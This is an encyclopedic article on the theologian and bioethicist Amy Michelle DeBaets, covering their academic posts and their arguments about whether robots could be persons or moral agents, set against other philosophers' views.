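# Amy Michelle DeBaets: career and work on robots, transhumanism and medical ethics

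## Training and posts, from 1997 onwards

Amy Michelle DeBaets is a theologian who also works in bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and the life sciences. They have written about robots, artificial intelligence and transhumanism, the movement that favours using technology to extend human abilities and lifespan far beyond present limits. They took a doctorate at Emory University in Atlanta in 2012, with a dissertation on robots as persons, and then worked at two US medical schools, one in Kansas City and one in Michigan. In *The Robot as Person*, DeBaets (2012) explains that the real subject was the person, a being that is a "who" rather than a "what" and so matters morally in itself, and that robots were only an example.

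### Degrees

DeBaets earned a B.A. and a B.S. from Truman State University, a public university in Missouri, in 1997, and an M.A. from Trinity International University, an evangelical institution in Illinois, in 2000. DeBaets then studied at Princeton Theological Seminary, a Presbyterian school in New Jersey that is separate from Princeton University, and received a Master of Divinity in 2006 and a Master of Theology in 2007. The Master of Divinity is the usual professional degree for people going into ministry, and the Master of Theology is a shorter course of advanced study taken after it. The title page of DeBaets's dissertation lists these degrees without their subjects, so it does not show whether the M.A. was already in bioethics.

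DeBaets earned a Ph.D. in Ethics and Society from Emory's Graduate Division of Religion. Elizabeth Bounds and Pamela Hall were the advisers, and the other committee members were Paul Wolpe, a bioethicist, and Ian McFarland, a systematic theologian. The committee could therefore judge both the medical ethics and the doctrine. It had no roboticist, so DeBaets had to rely on reading and earlier work in computing for the engineering.

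DeBaets studied robots mainly through theological anthropology, the branch of theology concerned with what a human being is in relation to God and other creatures. Its questions include how a finite creature can reach beyond itself and how freely people can act within limits they did not choose. Christian theologians have never treated "person" as a synonym for "human", since in the doctrine of the Trinity one God is three persons. DeBaets draws on this long history of thinking about personhood beyond the human, which she presents as a resource that robotics and psychology lack.

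By 2012, DeBaets had found only isolated theological works on robots and AI. Some were about the ideas of salvation implicit in popular books about robots, some discussed what AI might contribute to the dialogue between science and religion, and others treated robot-building as an example of human creativity within God's creation. Much had been written about robots outside theology, and DeBaets thought that work would benefit from some theology.

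### From bioethics to robots, by way of information technology

DeBaets became interested in personhood before robots, through their early work in bioethics, particularly on emerging technologies. They wanted to know what it is to be a human being, how "human" relates to "person", and why people have separate words for the two. There are many reasons to separate them in medicine. For example, an embryo and a patient who will never regain consciousness are both human in the biological sense, but people disagree about whether either is a person, and what a doctor may do can depend on the answer.

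DeBaets then spent seven years in information technology, which they call a detour. They entered the field when internet access was only beginning to spread. By the time they left, broadband was increasingly available, and phone calls, banking and libraries were moving onto digital networks. DeBaets names no employer and gives no dates for this work. The M.A. and the Master of Divinity are only six years apart, and the latter normally takes three years of study, so seven years of computing work cannot fit between them. Some of it must have overlapped with a degree. If DeBaets started in the later 1990s, as the remark about internet access suggests, then the bioethics and the computing probably overlapped for a while, and the path was less sequential than "detour" implies.

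Years of working in computing convinced DeBaets that information technology, biology and cognitive science were converging and would together greatly change human life. They also seem to have made DeBaets somewhat impatient with prediction. In the dissertation, DeBaets declines to be called a futurist and promises to consider technical bottlenecks and who is paying for the research.

DeBaets turned to robots partly to escape an argument. Advances in genetics and neuroscience were changing ideas of personal identity, and DeBaets, who had been studying these changes, found it hard to discuss them constructively because both the science and the questions had become politicized. The questions were whether human nature was inviolate or whether people could modify it with genetic technology, and whether they should. DeBaets offers no examples, but Americans were fighting over embryonic stem cells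 in the same years (President George W. Bush restricted federal funding for the research in August 2001), and people's views on what counts as a person tended to place them in one political camp or the other before the discussion started.

Studying robots offered a way to ask what a person is with much less controversy. People who build a humanoid machine are trying to make something like a human being, and they can do so without altering any existing human. They still have to decide what such a being would need, and each decision reflects a view of what a person is.

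It is debatable how much controversy DeBaets avoids by discussing robots instead of genetic modification. She claims only to have avoided "the most problematic politicizations", and is wise to be modest, since robots are also a political subject. Her introduction notes that more of the US funding for robotics was going to military and defence uses, while much of Japan's went to personal services for an ageing population. Arguments about genetic modification are also partly about what parents may choose for a child who cannot consent, and discussing a machine that nobody has yet built does little to help with those.

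### Two medical schools

By September 2014 DeBaets was at Kansas City University of Medicine and Biosciences, a Missouri school that trains osteopathic physicians, who are fully licensed doctors with additional training in treating the body by hand. DeBaets (2014) published *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* under that affiliation. The paper sets out what a machine would need to be a moral agent, a being whose decisions and actions can be morally good or bad. It appeared in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, a peer-reviewed online journal from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank close to the transhumanist movement.

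The essay's byline gives no job title or starting date, and little in the essay suggests that DeBaets worked among medical students. DeBaets mentions robots that might assist or replace nurses only briefly, in a list with soldiers and companions. The essay's practical aim perhaps fits that setting better, since DeBaets wanted criteria that both ethicists and engineers could use.

Medical students at the school, now called Kansas City University, can take a second degree in bioethics alongside their medical degree, according to the university's student profile *KCU osteopathic medical student extends studies into bioethics* (2024). The profile was published ten years after DeBaets's essay and doesn't show what DeBaets did there.

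The other post is at Oakland University in Rochester, Michigan. ReligionLink, a service that helps journalists find experts on religion, lists DeBaets as an assistant professor of medical humanities and clinical bioethics there. Medical humanities is the use of subjects such as history, literature and philosophy in training doctors.

The entry has no date, but the same wording appears in ReligionLink's *Religion and transhumanism*, a guide from about October 2018. The guide opens with a science story from "last month", in mid-September, and its latest suggested reading dates from 5 September 2018. Its editors have changed some entries since then. For example, they describe Russell Moore as editor-in-chief of *Christianity Today*, a job Moore took in 2022. DeBaets was therefore probably at Oakland by late 2018, although the editors could have added or revised the entry afterwards. No dated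 page shows that DeBaets is still there.

### Teaching bioethics to medical students

Oakland's medical school has a course, Medical Humanities and Clinical Bioethics, with nearly the same name as DeBaets's post. Wasserman (2021), a medical sociologist who directed the first part of the course, describes that part in a curriculum vitae as an autumn survey for first-year students that covers introductory ethical concepts, clinical communication and professionalism.

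The concepts in such a course usually include informed consent (a patient has to understand a treatment before agreeing to it), confidentiality, and the right to refuse care. Communication tends to mean practising hard conversations, such as telling someone that a disease is incurable. Professionalism covers how a doctor should behave towards patients and colleagues, including what to do about a mistake. The students are just starting their training, so the teacher's task is mostly to help them notice the moral side of decisions before they have to make them.

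When the bioethicist Abram Brummett joined the school as an assistant professor in 2020, Oakland University (2020) described the job as primarily teaching medical humanities and clinical bioethics to first- and second-year students. DeBaets held the same rank in the same subject, so the work was presumably similar, but neither Wasserman's outline nor the notice about Brummett shows what DeBaets taught.

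Teaching is also different from practising clinical ethics, the part of bioethics that helps patients, families and staff with decisions about particular cases. Hospitals often provide this help through a consultation service. For example, a family may want to continue life support that the doctors think is doing harm. If someone asks for a consultation, the ethicist talks to the people involved, finds out what the patient would have wanted, and tries to work out which courses of action are defensible. The Center for Practical Bioethics says that ethicists ask relevant questions more than they provide certain answers.

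At Oakland the same people may do both jobs. In May 2021 Beaumont Hospital in Royal Oak, Michigan, announced a clinical ethics consultation service for anyone there facing a moral disagreement or an ethical uncertainty. Oakland University's *OU, OUWB professors help tackle ethical questions at Beaumont Hospital, Royal Oak* (2021) lists the service's leaders as Wasserman, Brummett and Mark Navin, the chair of Oakland's philosophy department.

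DeBaets was not one of the three. Searches found no CV for DeBaets, no post in a hospital or health system and no publication on clinical ethics, so it is unclear whether they ever advised on cases or what they did after Oakland. The word "clinical" in a professor's title is, on its own, weak evidence of advising on cases, because the course name also includes it.

### The American Academy of Religion

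DeBaets remained active in religious studies alongside the medical teaching. ReligionLink also lists them as co-chair of the Human Enhancement and Transhumanism Unit of the American Academy of Religion, the main scholarly society for the study of religion in the United States. The unit, a standing group that organises sessions at the society's annual meeting, covers prosthetics, genetic modification and more speculative transhumanist hopes, such as copying a mind into a computer.

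The co-chair's job is largely editorial. Calvin Mercer, a scholar of religion who was co-chair from 2019 to 2021, describes it in East Carolina University's *Co-chair of the American Academy of Religion "Human Enhancement and Transhumanism" Unit* as helping to issue the call for papers, review the proposals without knowing who wrote them, and put together the annual programme. A co-chair therefore has some say in what scholars in the field discuss in a given year.

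In its call for the November 2026 meeting, the American Academy of Religion's *Human Enhancement and Transhumanism Unit* invites feminist, queer and postcolonial analyses, among others, and suggests that contributors look for religious beliefs implicit in transhumanism. DeBaets had already written along these lines in "Rapture of the Geeks", a chapter on feminism and the singularity (a predicted point when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence and change becomes extremely fast). The chapter is in the collection *Religion and Transhumanism*, according to the table of contents on the bookseller Schweitzer Online's site.

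DeBaets is no longer co-chair. The chairs for the 2026 meeting are Seth Villegas and Tom Berendt. An earlier American Academy of Religion page listed Stephen Garner as chair from 2021 and Jacob Boss from 2024. DeBaets is not on the steering committee in either list. The unit appears to have two chairs at a time, so DeBaets's term must have ended by 2024. If the ReligionLink entry goes back to 2018, DeBaets was probably co-chair around then, shortly before or alongside Mercer.

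## The 2012 dissertation on robots as persons

In the dissertation, DeBaets asks what makes a being a "who" rather than a "what", and tries not to prejudge the answer through word choice. They call the robots "humanoid" because "artificial intelligence" implies that intelligence is what counts and "android" comes from the Greek for a man. Nobody can test whether another being is conscious or only seems to be, so DeBaets sets consciousness aside and looks at observable things that tend to accompany it, such as social behaviour and learning. This keeps the project manageable, but it means DeBaets judges robots largely by behaviour, which is a weakness if a machine could behave in all these ways without being conscious.

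Theology is relevant because the early church developed its idea of a person in order to talk about God, first in the doctrine of the Trinity and then in 451, when the Council of Chalcedon declared that Christ was one person with two natures, divine and human. In this tradition, humans are persons in a derived sense, because God made them in the divine image. Angels are persons too, so the tradition could also accept a person built by humans.

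Other theologians had already disagreed about whether a robot could be a person. Noreen Herzfeld thought that relationships with machines were only projection. Russell Bjork, a computer scientist with a theology degree, thought that a soul could emerge in a complex enough machine, and that this would not diminish humans, just as a parent can love a second child without loving the first any less. DeBaets shares Bjork's conclusion but thinks it is wrong to equate being a person with having a soul.

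### Three features from robotics

DeBaets takes the first features of a person from two roboticists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Rodney Brooks argued that humans are very complicated machines, and that since they love and respect each other anyway, they could come to respect a robot. Cynthia Breazeal, his doctoral student, built Kismet, a robot that responded to people with speech and facial expressions. Her work suggested that people treat a robot personally when its face and body respond to them, whether or not it is otherwise intelligent.

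The features are embodiment, sociality and situatedness. Embodiment is having a physical presence through which decisions affect the world. DeBaets stresses that bodies bring pain as well as pleasure, and that no one can have the pleasure without the pain. Sociality is living in relationships that shape what one becomes. Human infants depend on others for so long that no one is self-made, although relationships also do a good deal of damage. Situatedness is existing in a particular environment and history that shape what a being does and learns. Two identical robots in different environments could become different individuals because they would have learned different things.

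DeBaets's argument rests on the idea that a mind is emergent, meaning that it arises from a complex system whose parts do not have minds. DeBaets claims only that nothing rules this out for a machine, and allows that carbon-based life might have some unknown property that other materials lack.

To show how far these features go, DeBaets distinguishes the objects of moral action, which others can treat well or badly, from its subjects, the moral agents who act. A robot can be an indirect object of moral action. DeBaets looks after a robotic vacuum cleaner because waste is foolish and the machine keeps the house clean, and an army maintains a landmine-clearing robot because it saves lives. A direct object is a being that people should treat well for its own sake.

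DeBaets's cat is one of these. She has a living body and relationships with the people and the other cat in the house, and her life there has made her who she is. Her existence is therefore good in itself, though it counts for less than a human's. But she isn't a moral agent. When she eats from the other cat's bowl, she knows the humans will be upset, but not that she has wronged the other cat.

Chimpanzees come closer. They grieve, comfort each other, hide fruit to avoid sharing it, and punish members of the group who cheat. DeBaets infers that chimpanzees have norms partly from how they react when one of them breaks a norm, and suggests that people might recognise a robot as being like themselves mainly when it chooses to lie or to be needlessly aggressive.

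The features from robotics are enough to give a being some value of its own. They are also necessary for moral agency, since an agent needs a way to act, someone to act towards and somewhere to act from. But they aren't sufficient for it, since a cat has them and isn't a moral agent, so DeBaets thinks robotics has to be supplemented with theology.

DeBaets uses the phrase "living embodiment" to explain why a cat has intrinsic value, but drops "living" when discussing robots, whose bodies they say need not be carbon-based. If being alive is part of what makes a cat matter, a robot needs some equivalent, and DeBaets doesn't say what it would be.

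The evidence from Breazeal's laboratory is also mostly about how people react to robots. Its robot Boxie, a cardboard box on wheels with a smile and a high voice, asked passers-by for help, and the great majority responded kindly. DeBaets knows that this doesn't make Boxie a person, but it shows that people can treat even a very simple machine like one.

### Hefner and Waters

For the theology, DeBaets draws on two writers who disagree about technology. Philip Hefner, a Lutheran theologian, describes humans as "created co-creators". They did not choose how evolution shaped them, but it gave them brains flexible enough to change their surroundings, and freedom emerged from that flexibility. Hefner holds that God wants them to use this freedom to bring about a wholesome future for nature and for one another. In his view, they resemble God mainly in being free to create, and they are responsible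 for what they create.

Brent Waters, a Congregationalist ethicist, starts from the same evolutionary history but draws nearly the opposite lesson. He argues that being embodied, finite and mortal is a good part of the life God has entrusted to humans, and that God confirmed this by being born and dying as a human being in Christ. In his view, people who keep trying to escape their limits end up depending on the technology that was supposed to free them, so real freedom lies in living within those limits. Waters accepts ordinary medicine, which DeBaets finds hard to reconcile with his other views.

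DeBaets uses Hefner and Waters to correct each other. Hefner's picture tends to justify any inventive project, whatever harm it does, and barely covers people whose freedom others have taken away. Waters puts so much emphasis on accepting limits that he comes close to accepting suffering and injustice that people could do something about.

The best argument against both comes from Katie Cannon, an ethicist who wrote about black women under American slavery. Slaveholders controlled these women's work, bodies and children, yet the women still made some spaces of freedom for themselves. It would be disingenuous to describe them simply as free creators, and worse to advise them to embrace their limits. DeBaets also attributes the two men's blind spots to their being educated, straight, white and Western, and asserts that Hefner has never known himself to be anything but creative and free. That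 is a strong claim about someone's life, and the argument from Cannon's example doesn't need it.

Hefner and Waters do agree that humans have no soul separate from the body. DeBaets takes the same view and admits that it is a minority position among Christians. The view matters for robots because, if it is right, they would not be missing an immaterial soul that no engineer could supply.

Neither Hefner nor Waters discusses persons other than humans, so the step from their work to robots is DeBaets's own. It is a large step, because they describe what human life is like, and that doesn't automatically give a test for being a person. It gives one only if the features they describe are the ones that make humans persons, which DeBaets mostly assumes.

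### The theological features

DeBaets takes a set of paired opposites from the two theologians, along with the claim that a full person lives with both sides of each pair.

The first is freedom and constraint. People cannot bring about world peace by wanting it, but they can live peaceably with their neighbours and are responsible for whether they do. A robot would likewise need real freedom to pursue the good in a given situation, however limited its options.

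Christians have long worried that if God controls everything, then human freedom is an illusion. DeBaets borrows an answer from the theologian Kathryn Tanner, who argues that God's action and human action don't compete, because God acts from beyond the created world and makes human freedom possible. This answer doesn't obviously apply to robots, because a robot's designers are part of the created world, and the more tightly they control what it does, the less freedom it has.

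DeBaets next discusses goodness and fallenness, the idea that God made the world good but it has gone wrong, in its institutions as well as in individuals. A robot that was a moral agent would need to know good from evil and to want the good, at least most of the time. It would need only common-sense morality, not an ethical theory. DeBaets doesn't expect it to be perfect, since humans are unlikely to make anything morally better than themselves.

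The last pair is finitude and transcendence. People are limited and want to reach beyond their limits, and DeBaets thinks the religious impulse comes from this. In a robot, transcendence might begin as curiosity about the world beyond what it knew, then develop into a wish to be useful to others and eventually into a search for meaning in its own existence. DeBaets writes, "When a robot desires God, we cannot but admit that it is a person." The desire for God is sufficient for personhood but apparently not necessary, because DeBaets also imagines robots that are persons and don't believe in any god. DeBaets would perhaps presume that a robot was a person once it began to question whether the world was just.

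A robot would meet half of each pair automatically, because any machine is finite and constrained, and anything humans make will share their faults. The harder tests are freedom, goodness and transcendence, along with some awareness of falling short of them. DeBaets says something similar about the cat, who lives in a good but fallen world without the moral sense to make either the goodness or the fallenness her own.

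DeBaets then asks whether a robot could be in the image of God. The Bible says that God made humans in this image but not what the image consists of. Many theologians said it was reason, which DeBaets rejects because the text doesn't support it and because people used it to rank educated white men above everyone else. Others have proposed the capacity for relationships, or moral awareness. Some have said that the image is God's choice to have a relationship with humans, but then it is unclear why other creatures are not in the image too, since God means to redeem all of creation.

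DeBaets prefers Tanner's reading, which begins with the New Testament statement that Christ is the image of God. In this reading, humans are in God's image because they can become more like Christ. All humans need this change equally, and God has chosen all of them for it, so the reading does not rank people by holiness. A robot with a spiritual life of its own could perhaps change in the same way.

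There are two problems with this. The ability to change is itself a capacity, so DeBaets still partly relies on the approach they criticise. Much of their case for the importance of the body also rests on God having become flesh in Christ, and a theologian would first want to know whether Christ's life in human flesh could do for a machine what it does for humans.

### Work, war and companionship

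DeBaets thinks engineers should often use the criteria to avoid building robots that are persons. DeBaets wants robots that clear landmines or clean up nuclear accidents to be good at the job but have no self-awareness, since there is little point in sparing a human by endangering another person. Even in safe work such as surgery, designing a person for a single task would deny it a choice of career. Robots that decide whether to kill need more judgement, and DeBaets would like them to calm violent situations as well as obey the laws of war. But DeBaets fears that a country whose soldiers are safe at home will go to war more readily and stay in it longer.

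DeBaets thought that only a robot with a sense of transcendence might be able to do original research or make art. AI systems now do original research, but nobody has shown that they have this sense, so creative work seems to be poor evidence that a machine is a person.

Companionship is the case where DeBaets prefers a person to a robot. The sex robots of 2012 had idealised female bodies and no wishes of their own. DeBaets expected their owners, nearly all of them men, to learn from them that women are there to provide a service. The evidence for this is an experiment on video games and people's reactions to real violence, which is indirect at best.

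A more conversational "girlfriend" that always agreed with its owner might be worse, because a realistic exchange carries over more easily into how he treats real women. DeBaets also cites Sherry Turkle, who studies how people relate to technology and warned that robots built to be friends seem to offer an emotional connection they can't provide.

Such a robot has a body, responds to its owner and may learn the habits of the household, so it has embodiment and at least the beginnings of sociality and situatedness. If it can't refuse, it has no meaningful freedom. It doesn't want anything good for itself or its owner, and it has no interests outside the relationship. DeBaets suggests that the ultimate test might be whether the robot could leave an owner who mistreated it. A robot that could leave would not be a slave, and its owner would have to learn to treat it decently. DeBaets thinks companies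 are less likely to build this kind, which seems right because few customers would pay for a robot that might leave them.

A robot that met all the criteria could even be a friend in Aristotle's highest sense, in which two good people each want the other's good for the other's own sake. Such friendships are rare among humans, and DeBaets expects them to be rarer still between humans and robots.

Simpler companion robots can also help. A robotic dog could keep an elderly person company and call for help in an emergency, and an autistic child might find a robot easier to practise with than a person. The danger is that families and institutions will supply the robot and then stop visiting, or skip the therapy meant to follow.

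This helps to explain the dissertation's last recommendation, which DeBaets repeats in the abstract, that engineers should design robots for human flourishing first so that robotic flourishing can follow. She doesn't fully argue for this order, but the rest of the dissertation suggests two reasons. One is that the humans already exist. Public money spent on a robotic assistant can't be spent on a problem like malaria, which then affected about 225 million people a year. The assistant would go to the rich first and probably put cleaners and taxi drivers out of work.

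The other reason is that robots reflect the people who make them. A society that wants obedient companions will build slaves, and if those robots ever became persons, they would begin life as slaves. "First" is therefore best read as advice about the order of tasks. It can't mean that a robot that is already a person must wait, because DeBaets holds that a person matters in itself.

### Wales and Reiss on robot persons

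In *The Icon and the Idol*, Wales (2023), of Hillsdale College, also starts with the Trinity but reaches the opposite conclusion, that robots can't be persons. In ancient Rome a *persona* was a mask and later a social role, so being someone meant performing properly. Christians believed that Father, Son and Holy Spirit exist by giving themselves to one another, and came to think of a person as a subject with an inner life who can give themselves to someone else in love. Wales argues that a robot has no inner life and so has nothing to give, and that engineers couldn't change this because persons can't emerge from an arrangement of matter.

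Wales illustrates the danger with a twelfth-century version of the story of Tristan, who has a mechanical copy of Queen Ysolt made after they are parted. He kisses it and rages at it, but finds only his own feelings in it. Wales calls the copy an idol, but says robots can also be icons, which direct people towards something beyond themselves. In a romance of the same period, automata in a great hall correct the guests' dress and manners so that they can talk to each other properly. DeBaets could accept nearly all of this as an account of the companion robots on sale, but she and Wales disagree about whether a robot could ever be more than that.

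Wales's most serious point is that if behaviour decides who is a person, people who can't produce the behaviour are at risk, as unwanted newborns were in Rome. Wales therefore counts as persons all members of any kind that is ordinarily capable of self-giving, including those who are too young or too disabled to do it. A newborn doesn't question the justice of the world, so DeBaets needs an answer to this. They do say that beings have the features in varying degrees throughout life, that lacking some of them doesn't remove a being's intrinsic value, and that all humans are equally in God's image. This protects the newborn, but it means that humans are persons because of God's choice while robots have to qualify by their conduct, and DeBaets gives no clear reason for the difference.

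The following reply to Wales is reconstructed from the dissertation's premises, and DeBaets did not write it. DeBaets believes that God made human minds out of matter, through evolution, without adding a soul. If God can create persons that way, then the fact that a robot is made only of matter doesn't rule out God creating a robot person through the work of engineers. Wales relies on a reading of Genesis in which God creates humans specially, and leaves the wider debate about future robots for later. DeBaets's position seems stronger on this point, at least against the claim that robot persons are impossible.

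DeBaets could add that nobody observes anyone else's inner life, and that people infer it from conduct. This part of the reply is weaker. Other humans have similar bodies and upbringings, which supports the inference, but a company can design a robot to behave in exactly the ways that persuade people. A program trained on human writing can produce a moving prayer. The most convincing evidence would be conduct that nobody had designed or rewarded, which is one reason giving a robot the option to leave is a better test than looking for affection.

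By contrast, Reiss (2023), in *Is It Possible That Robots Will Not One Day Become Persons?*, concludes that some robots probably will. Reiss, a professor of science education at University College London, argues that humans, perhaps along with their closest relatives, would have to be exceptional for no robot ever to become a person. Evolution produced persons from lifeless matter, and every human grows from a single cell that isn't a person. Even if persons have to be carbon-based, engineers are already building small machines out of animal muscle and frog cells.

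These are good reasons to doubt that robot persons are impossible, but weaker reasons to think they are likely. Evolution took more than three billion years to get from the first life to humans, and its success with cells is weak evidence that engineers will succeed with machines.

Reiss also points out that societies have kept widening the class of persons. Canadian women, for example, became "persons" under the country's constitution only after a court ruling in 1929. DeBaets uses a similar history of Christian churches, which they call widening the circle of grace, but is more careful with it. The people the churches let in were already persons, while a robot would be a new kind of person. Past injustice is a reason to take a robot's claim to personhood seriously, but it isn't evidence that the claim is true.

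Reiss's criteria are self-awareness, rationality and moral awareness. DeBaets would probably welcome moral awareness and resist the other two, though this is again a reconstruction, since they regard self-awareness as untestable and object to how people have used rationality. Reiss mentions the mirror test, in which an animal shows self-awareness by investigating a mark on its own forehead, but an engineer could program a robot to pass it.

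Reiss expects people to increasingly see robots as persons, whatever philosophers and theologians decide, and repeats the story of a soldier who ran 50 metres under machine-gun fire to rescue a damaged robot. DeBaets had warned about this kind of attachment in 2012 and advised against building battlefield robots that called for help when hit.

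## The 2014 essay on robots as moral agents

Two years after the dissertation, DeBaets narrowed the question to moral agency in *Can a Robot Pursue the Good?* and mostly set aside whether a moral machine would also be a person.

DeBaets also drops most of the dissertation's theology. She does not mention the Trinity, the image of God, Hefner or Waters, and she brings up God and the soul mainly as things a moral agent can do without. Some of the dissertation's ideas survive in secular form. Sociality becomes empathy, and goodness and fallenness become the idea of a machine that aims at the good but will still make mistakes. Nothing replaces transcendence. Omitting the theology suits an essay meant for engineers as well as ethicists, but it leaves little about what people would owe such a machine. DeBaets also states in the abstract that moral machines would not diminish human personhood, but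 she hardly argues for this in the essay.

### The definitions and the argument

DeBaets wanted new criteria partly because the familiar ones were poor. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics require a robot not to harm people, to obey them and to protect itself, in that order of priority. An engineer implementing them would have to anticipate every way a person can come to harm, and the laws don't settle what to do when two people give opposite orders. Colin Allen and colleagues had considered a moral Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its answers from a human's. But matching humans is the wrong target, because they often behave badly in ways people wouldn't accept from a machine.

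In the essay, DeBaets calls an agent or action "moral" if it has a non-accidental orientation toward the good. A dog that trips a burglar while chasing a ball does good only by accident. An agent that fails at the good is immoral but still counts as a moral agent. The definition excludes only amoral things, which have no orientation toward the good. DeBaets leaves open what the good is.

In the essay, an "agent" is the place where decisions and actions originate, such as a brain or a processing centre. DeBaets limits the discussion to discrete entities and leaves out institutions and looser processes.

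DeBaets argues that a being that fits both definitions needs embodiment, learning, empathy and a teleology toward the good, meaning that its designers made it to aim at the good and that it wants to. It doesn't need other things people often demand, such as a soul. In her view, robots in 2014 already had all four features in rudimentary form, though no single machine came close to combining them. Engineers would have to improve and combine these features, but would not need a new kind of technology. She therefore answers the question of whether machines can become moral agents with "a resounding: Probably".

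DeBaets presents the four conditions as necessary. The conclusion follows only if they are also sufficient, which DeBaets supports only indirectly, by rejecting other candidate conditions one at a time. Embodiment and teleology nearly repeat the definitions, since an agent acts in the world and a moral agent aims at the good. A reader who accepts the definitions could still dispute learning and empathy, so the argument depends mostly on those two conditions.

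### What each condition adds

Embodiment has the same role as in the dissertation, and also lets the agent respond to the results of its decisions. The body can be remote, so that the agent decides in one place and acts in another, or it can be spread over several places at once. But DeBaets insists that morality can't be solely virtual.

For DeBaets, an agent must learn from past events, including its mistakes, by changing how it makes decisions, not just by collecting data. The simple form of learning makes the agent better at following its existing rules, while the advanced form lets it rewrite them, which DeBaets compares to the beginnings of virtue.

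Empathy lets the agent recognize that someone else is there. It requires at least a rudimentary theory of mind, an understanding that others have their own thoughts and needs. A robot might detect these from body language, signs of stress or tone of voice. In DeBaets's example, a robot rushing in to help must be able to tell a toddler from a magazine rack.

DeBaets includes teleology because an agent could have the other three and use them for anything. DeBaets disagrees sharply with J. Storrs Hall, a writer on AI who expected machines far more intelligent than humans to become moral on their own because morality is a good strategy. DeBaets thinks someone has to design the aim into the machine, although it needn't belong to any one ethical theory.

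DeBaets compares the list with the one Floridi and Sanders proposed in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). Their conditions are interactivity (changing state in response to a stimulus), autonomy (changing state without one) and adaptability (changing the rules by which state changes). Whether something meets them depends on the level of detail used to describe it.

Floridi and Sanders's adaptability is close to DeBaets's learning, their interactivity overlaps with her embodiment, and their autonomy is roughly the idea that decisions start with the agent. They have no counterpart to her empathy and teleology. They treat morality as a threshold on observable features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. They accept that such an agent may have no free will, mental states or responsibility.

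Suppose a program adjusts insulin doses, sometimes acts unprompted and revises its own dosing rules. On Floridi and Sanders's account, it could be a morally good agent as long as every dose stayed within the safe range. For DeBaets, it would not be a moral agent at all, because it does not know that there is a patient. DeBaets's criteria are closer to what people ordinarily mean by a moral agent, but they are harder to apply, because anyone can check the doses in a log but not whether the program understands that it is treating someone.

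### What a moral agent can do without

The most commonly proposed requirement for moral agency is great intelligence. DeBaets accepts that an agent needs enough intelligence to make choices, learn and empathise, but rejects the suggestion by the futurists Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec that more computing power would eventually produce morality. Her best evidence, given in an endnote, is that people with developmental disabilities, including some who don't speak, can lead fully moral or immoral lives, but not amoral ones. This shows that agency doesn't vary with intelligence among humans, but not how little intelligence a machine would need, because a person who doesn't speak may still have a rich understanding of other people.

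Following rules isn't enough to make a machine a moral agent either. A moral agent has to act when the rules conflict and sometimes has to set them aside, so it needs some choice about which goods to pursue and how. A machine that breaks down when its rules conflict is only carrying out its programming.

DeBaets applies this to the roboticist Ronald Arkin's argument that robots could behave more ethically in war than soldiers by always following the laws of war and their mission's rules of engagement. He said they wouldn't tire, rape or take revenge, and engineers could design them to sacrifice themselves instead of taking risky actions. DeBaets replies that such robots would probably not be moral agents in the full sense but could be extremely important in preventing atrocities. This is a large concession because it separates being a moral agent from behaving well, and it suggests that an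 army that wants fewer massacres might do better with a machine that can't set rules aside.

DeBaets is still uneasy about "ethical" killing machines and cites a 2005 newspaper report that the US Army might replace all its soldiers with robots within 20 to 25 years. The Pentagon cancelled the programme behind that forecast in 2009, five years before the essay came out.

DeBaets expects that robots that became moral agents would be mostly free of greed and lust but would have faults of their own. They might take people too literally, miss a deception, or keep reordering their priorities while someone needed help.

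Complete freedom is unnecessary because, as in the dissertation, nobody has it. A machine could be free within the limits of its design.

DeBaets says of human-like consciousness that "the proof is in the pudding", and that what an agent decides and does matters at least as much as the processing behind it. DeBaets is arguing against the philosopher John Searle, who imagined someone in a room answering questions in Chinese by following a rulebook without understanding the language. DeBaets complains that Searle and others demand a vague "something" that machines can by definition never have. This is a bit unfair to Searle, who thought that brains were machines and that they did understand. He argued that running a program isn't enough for understanding, and DeBaets doesn't answer that argument in the essay.

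DeBaets again doesn't require a moral agent to have an immaterial soul. DeBaets doesn't require a sense of God either, because atheists can be good, but allows that believing in a deity might in some cases encourage a robot to behave better.

### Wanting the good without feeling anything

DeBaets requires a moral agent to "desire" to be moral, but also wants to avoid the problem of consciousness. The essay doesn't define desire, and if desire is a feeling, these two aims are difficult to combine.

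*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) offers a useful definition of consciousness. A state is conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is when pain hurts. On a popular view in philosophy, a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action. Someone can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling anything about the marker. A machine could similarly have a lasting desire for other people to be well off, and act on it. Semler adds that most philosophers already reject the idea that people act only for their own pleasure, so the good feeling that comes from helping can't be essential to moral motivation.

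Semler's wider argument covers the capacities for intentional action, moral concepts, responding to moral reasons and moral understanding. Feelings help humans with each of these, but Semler thinks something else could serve the same function. A person who has never been a refugee can understand why being one matters morally, though one could object that this person has at least suffered in some way. Semler admits that no existing being has moral understanding without any consciousness, so the claim is partly speculative. Semler's main aim is to make opponents explain what feeling adds. DeBaets makes a similar demand of Searle but doesn't examine each capacity.

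Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, object on different grounds. Following Aristotle, they hold that moral agents perform voluntary acts, which come from the agent's own will and from knowing what the act is for. A machine can work out the means to a goal, but its designers supply the goal. They class what machines do as production, like making a chair, which is judged by the quality of the result, whereas a generous act has to come from generosity. They conclude that interactivity, autonomy and adaptability aren't enough for moral agency without a will. DeBaets adds a desire for the good to that list, but designers install that desire, so the objection still applies.

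DeBaets could reply that nobody chooses their aims from scratch. People get their sense of right and wrong largely from evolution and upbringing, and her essay allows for freedom within ends that someone else has set. Sison and Redín themselves say that all human action ultimately aims at flourishing, an end no human chose. So being unable to choose an ultimate end can't disqualify machines from moral agency.

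Their remaining claim is that human aims arise within a living being that has a soul, while a machine's aims come from outside. They concede that nobody can verify the soul empirically. Without it, they would need another reason why an aim that came from evolution is a person's own, but an aim that came from an engineer could never be a machine's own. DeBaets seems to have the stronger argument here, though only for the claim that machine agents are possible.

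Part of the critique is also out of date. Sison and Redín argued in 2021 that the best candidates for moral agency were limited to single domains such as chess, while moral agency covers all of life. Language models now work across a very wide range of domains.

### Whether behaviour is enough for empathy

DeBaets thought empathy might be the hardest condition, largely because people would wonder whether a robot's empathy was real or only there to produce an effect on them. She responded in an endnote that if something walks, quacks and looks like a duck, perhaps people should consider it one "in the absence of other evidence".

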